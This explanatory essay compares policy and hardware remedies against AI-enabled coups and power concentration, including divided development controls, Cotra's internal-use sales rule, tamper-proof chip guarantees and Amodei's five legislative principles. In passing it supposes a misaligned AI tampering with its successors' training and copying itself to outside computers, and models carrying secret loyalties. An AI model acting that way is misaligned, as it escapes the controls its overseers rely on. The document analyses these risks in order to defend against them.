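The people who run an AI company are best placed to corrupt its AI. One defence is to have different teams write the rules for the AI's behaviour, turn those rules into training data, and train the model, with several people reviewing all the code. Anyone using a version without safeguards would need permission from more than one person, and the system would record what they did with it.

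The same controls would make it harder for a misaligned AI to tamper with its successors, if people still do some of the reviewing. If copies of one AI wrote the code, reviewed it and checked the logs, dividing the work would achieve little. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that human teams control separate stages of development even after AI can do all the work.

Two people could still conspire, and a chief executive could abolish the controls. Researchers constantly retrain models for ordinary experiments, and any retraining could remove safeguards. Reviews take time, and records could later become evidence in a lawsuit against the company. The coup report suggests that controls that impose little burden may last longer because a leader will have fewer excuses to remove them. It also argues that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity appears, so even removable controls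 could prevent some coups.

Protecting a model's weights keeps them from criminals and makes it harder for an AI to copy itself to outside computers. But it also protects the leader's lead, because theft is one way for followers to catch up. A company that improves security by letting only a few executives use its best model increases the danger of a coup. To help with both dangers, security has to restrain those executives too.

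### Selling what the company uses

Cotra proposes two ways to keep a leading company in check. First, companies would have to train their AI to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training it differently. Second, they would have to let anyone buy any model they use internally. An outside body would need to verify that they did both.

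The sales rule would stop a company from quietly building up a large number of AIs much better than anyone else's. The government, competitors and the public could use the same model to defend themselves, and outsiders would learn sooner what it could do. But customers would also need enough computing power to run the model. A company that ran a million copies for itself and sold capacity for only a thousand would obey the rule while keeping most of its advantage, so the rule would also need to cover price and quantity.

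A company that sold a dangerous model to keep using it internally would make misuse more likely. It could instead stop using the model, which would slow its research and leave more time for safety. But it would also lose the model's help with safety research, and an exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse because it often looks like ordinary AI research. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Under Cotra's rule, it could not use those models internally in the meantime.

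A commenter on Cotra's essay thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, with the executive branch controlling the AI's values and who can use it. Cotra's rules would then have to bind the government, and an outside body would find them much harder to enforce.

### Chips that guarantee a rival's access

Sharing AI between countries is harder, because a country might worry that its rival would copy the model or remove its safeguards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes solving this by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might also destroy the AI chip.

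The second processor could prove facts about the chip's work without revealing the rest. For instance, it could show that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing power. It could also enforce rules, such as by blocking large training jobs that lack permission.

The use most relevant to sharing power is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. America could send an encrypted model to sealed chips in China. China could then use the model privately, without America being able to take it away, but could not copy it or strip its safeguards. This would give a rival much of the benefit of open weights without letting terrorists have the model.

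But because the access is irrevocable, the developer couldn't withdraw the model if it turned out to be misaligned. An emergency switch that required both countries' consent would reduce this problem, though they might disagree about whether there was an emergency. China would also depend on a model whose goals it could not fully inspect, and would reasonably suspect the model of a secret loyalty to America, so it would need to audit the model, perhaps on the same sealed chips.

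Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe other ways to preserve a balance of power. States could cap the computing power used to train a model, but as algorithms improved, developers could train more capable models under the same cap. States could cap capabilities instead, but they would need tests that a developer couldn't cheat. Or each bloc could be able to switch off much of the other's AI computing, which would give the weaker side leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. This arrangement would be dangerous if hospitals and power grids relied on the same chips.

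A leader would rather promise not to threaten other countries' sovereignty, for example by not building weapons that could defeat their nuclear deterrents, because this would let it keep its technological lead. Aarne and Petrie point out that the followers would be far weaker by the time the leader discovered a weapon the agreement hadn't foreseen. Followers therefore have reason to demand a balance of power early, while they still have economic and military leverage.

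All of this depends on chips that neither side can secretly alter. Each bloc could make its own control processor, and every device would contain both and lock if their outputs didn't match. Inspectors could also take apart a sample of finished devices. Testing one in 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. Sampling at that rate is adequate against a country that needs thousands of altered chips to train a model in secret, but nearly useless against one that wants to steal a model, because a single altered device might be enough.

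Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the hardware guarantees is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure. The countries that make AI chips and the rivals that use them would have to agree, and somebody would have to track the ordinary chips that already exist. The guarantees would mainly protect states from each other. Similar hardware could help keep military AI under lawful civilian command, but only if a government accepted limits on itself.

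### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines American legislation that needs no new hardware. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
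2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry, by blocking models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

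The rules about internal use are especially valuable because the danger of a coup or a loss of control can arise before a company sells anything. The evaluators would need instructions to look for secret loyalties and unusual access by executives, because a company with excellent defences against bioweapons could still help its leader seize power.

The power to block models would restrain a reckless or ambitious company, but a president could also use it to punish companies that resisted him. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power even though he expects contested judgements, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks for the public. The power would be safer if courts could quickly overturn a decision.

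Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both provisions. These leave some authority with state governments and courts, so a friendly administration in Washington couldn't excuse a company from every obligation.

The waiting period could reduce both dangers. It would leave more time for safety research, and slower progress would make a given lead less powerful. If only the leader had to wait, however, its competitors would catch up, which would reduce its power but tighten the race. If a company could sell a new model during the wait, the rule would also have to stop its customers from using the model to improve their own AI.

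Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay would be modest. A 60–90 day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, though these are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than rely on safety thresholds. A cap would also stop a company with ten times its rival's chips from using all of them to get further ahead.

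Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout, whereas the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In September, Karpf (2026) complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. The new steps do require some sacrifice from the company, but Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

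A law is far from certain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and are likely to regulate AI more actively. A public-affairs professor interviewed for the article expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, while another professor thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

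### The remedies compared

The table gives the most likely direction of each effect.

| Remedy | Concentration of power | Technical risk | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep several developers level | Lower | Higher, because each has less time for safety | Governments and the leading developers |
| Merge Western projects | Higher | Uncertain, depending mostly on China's response | The US government and the companies |
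| Release weights | Lower, but chips stay concentrated | Higher risk of misuse, and no recall | The developer |
| Sell older weights to competitors | Lower | Somewhat higher risk of theft and racing | A regulator able to compel the leader |
| Audit for hidden objectives | Lower | Lower | Developers, who must open their data and code |
| Train AI to put the law first | Lower, unless a ruler rewrites the law | Lower if the training works | Developers, and governments that buy AI |
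| Log use and divide authority | Lower | Lower | Company leaders, or a regulator |
| Secure models against theft | Lower if it restrains executives, but it protects the leader's lead | Lower | Developers, with government help |
| Sell any model used internally | Lower | Higher risk of misuse, but less hidden capability | Legislators and an outside inspector |
| Guarantee rivals access through hardware | Lower between states, with little effect within them | Safeguards stay on, but a flawed model is hard to withdraw | Chip-making states and the rival powers |
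| Put evaluators inside companies | Lower if they also look for power grabs | Lower | Companies, or Congress and the president |
| Let the government block models | Lower for companies, higher for the executive branch | Lower | Congress and the president |
| Impose a waiting period | Lower, because the same lead is worth less | Lower | Congress and the president, and China for a long delay |
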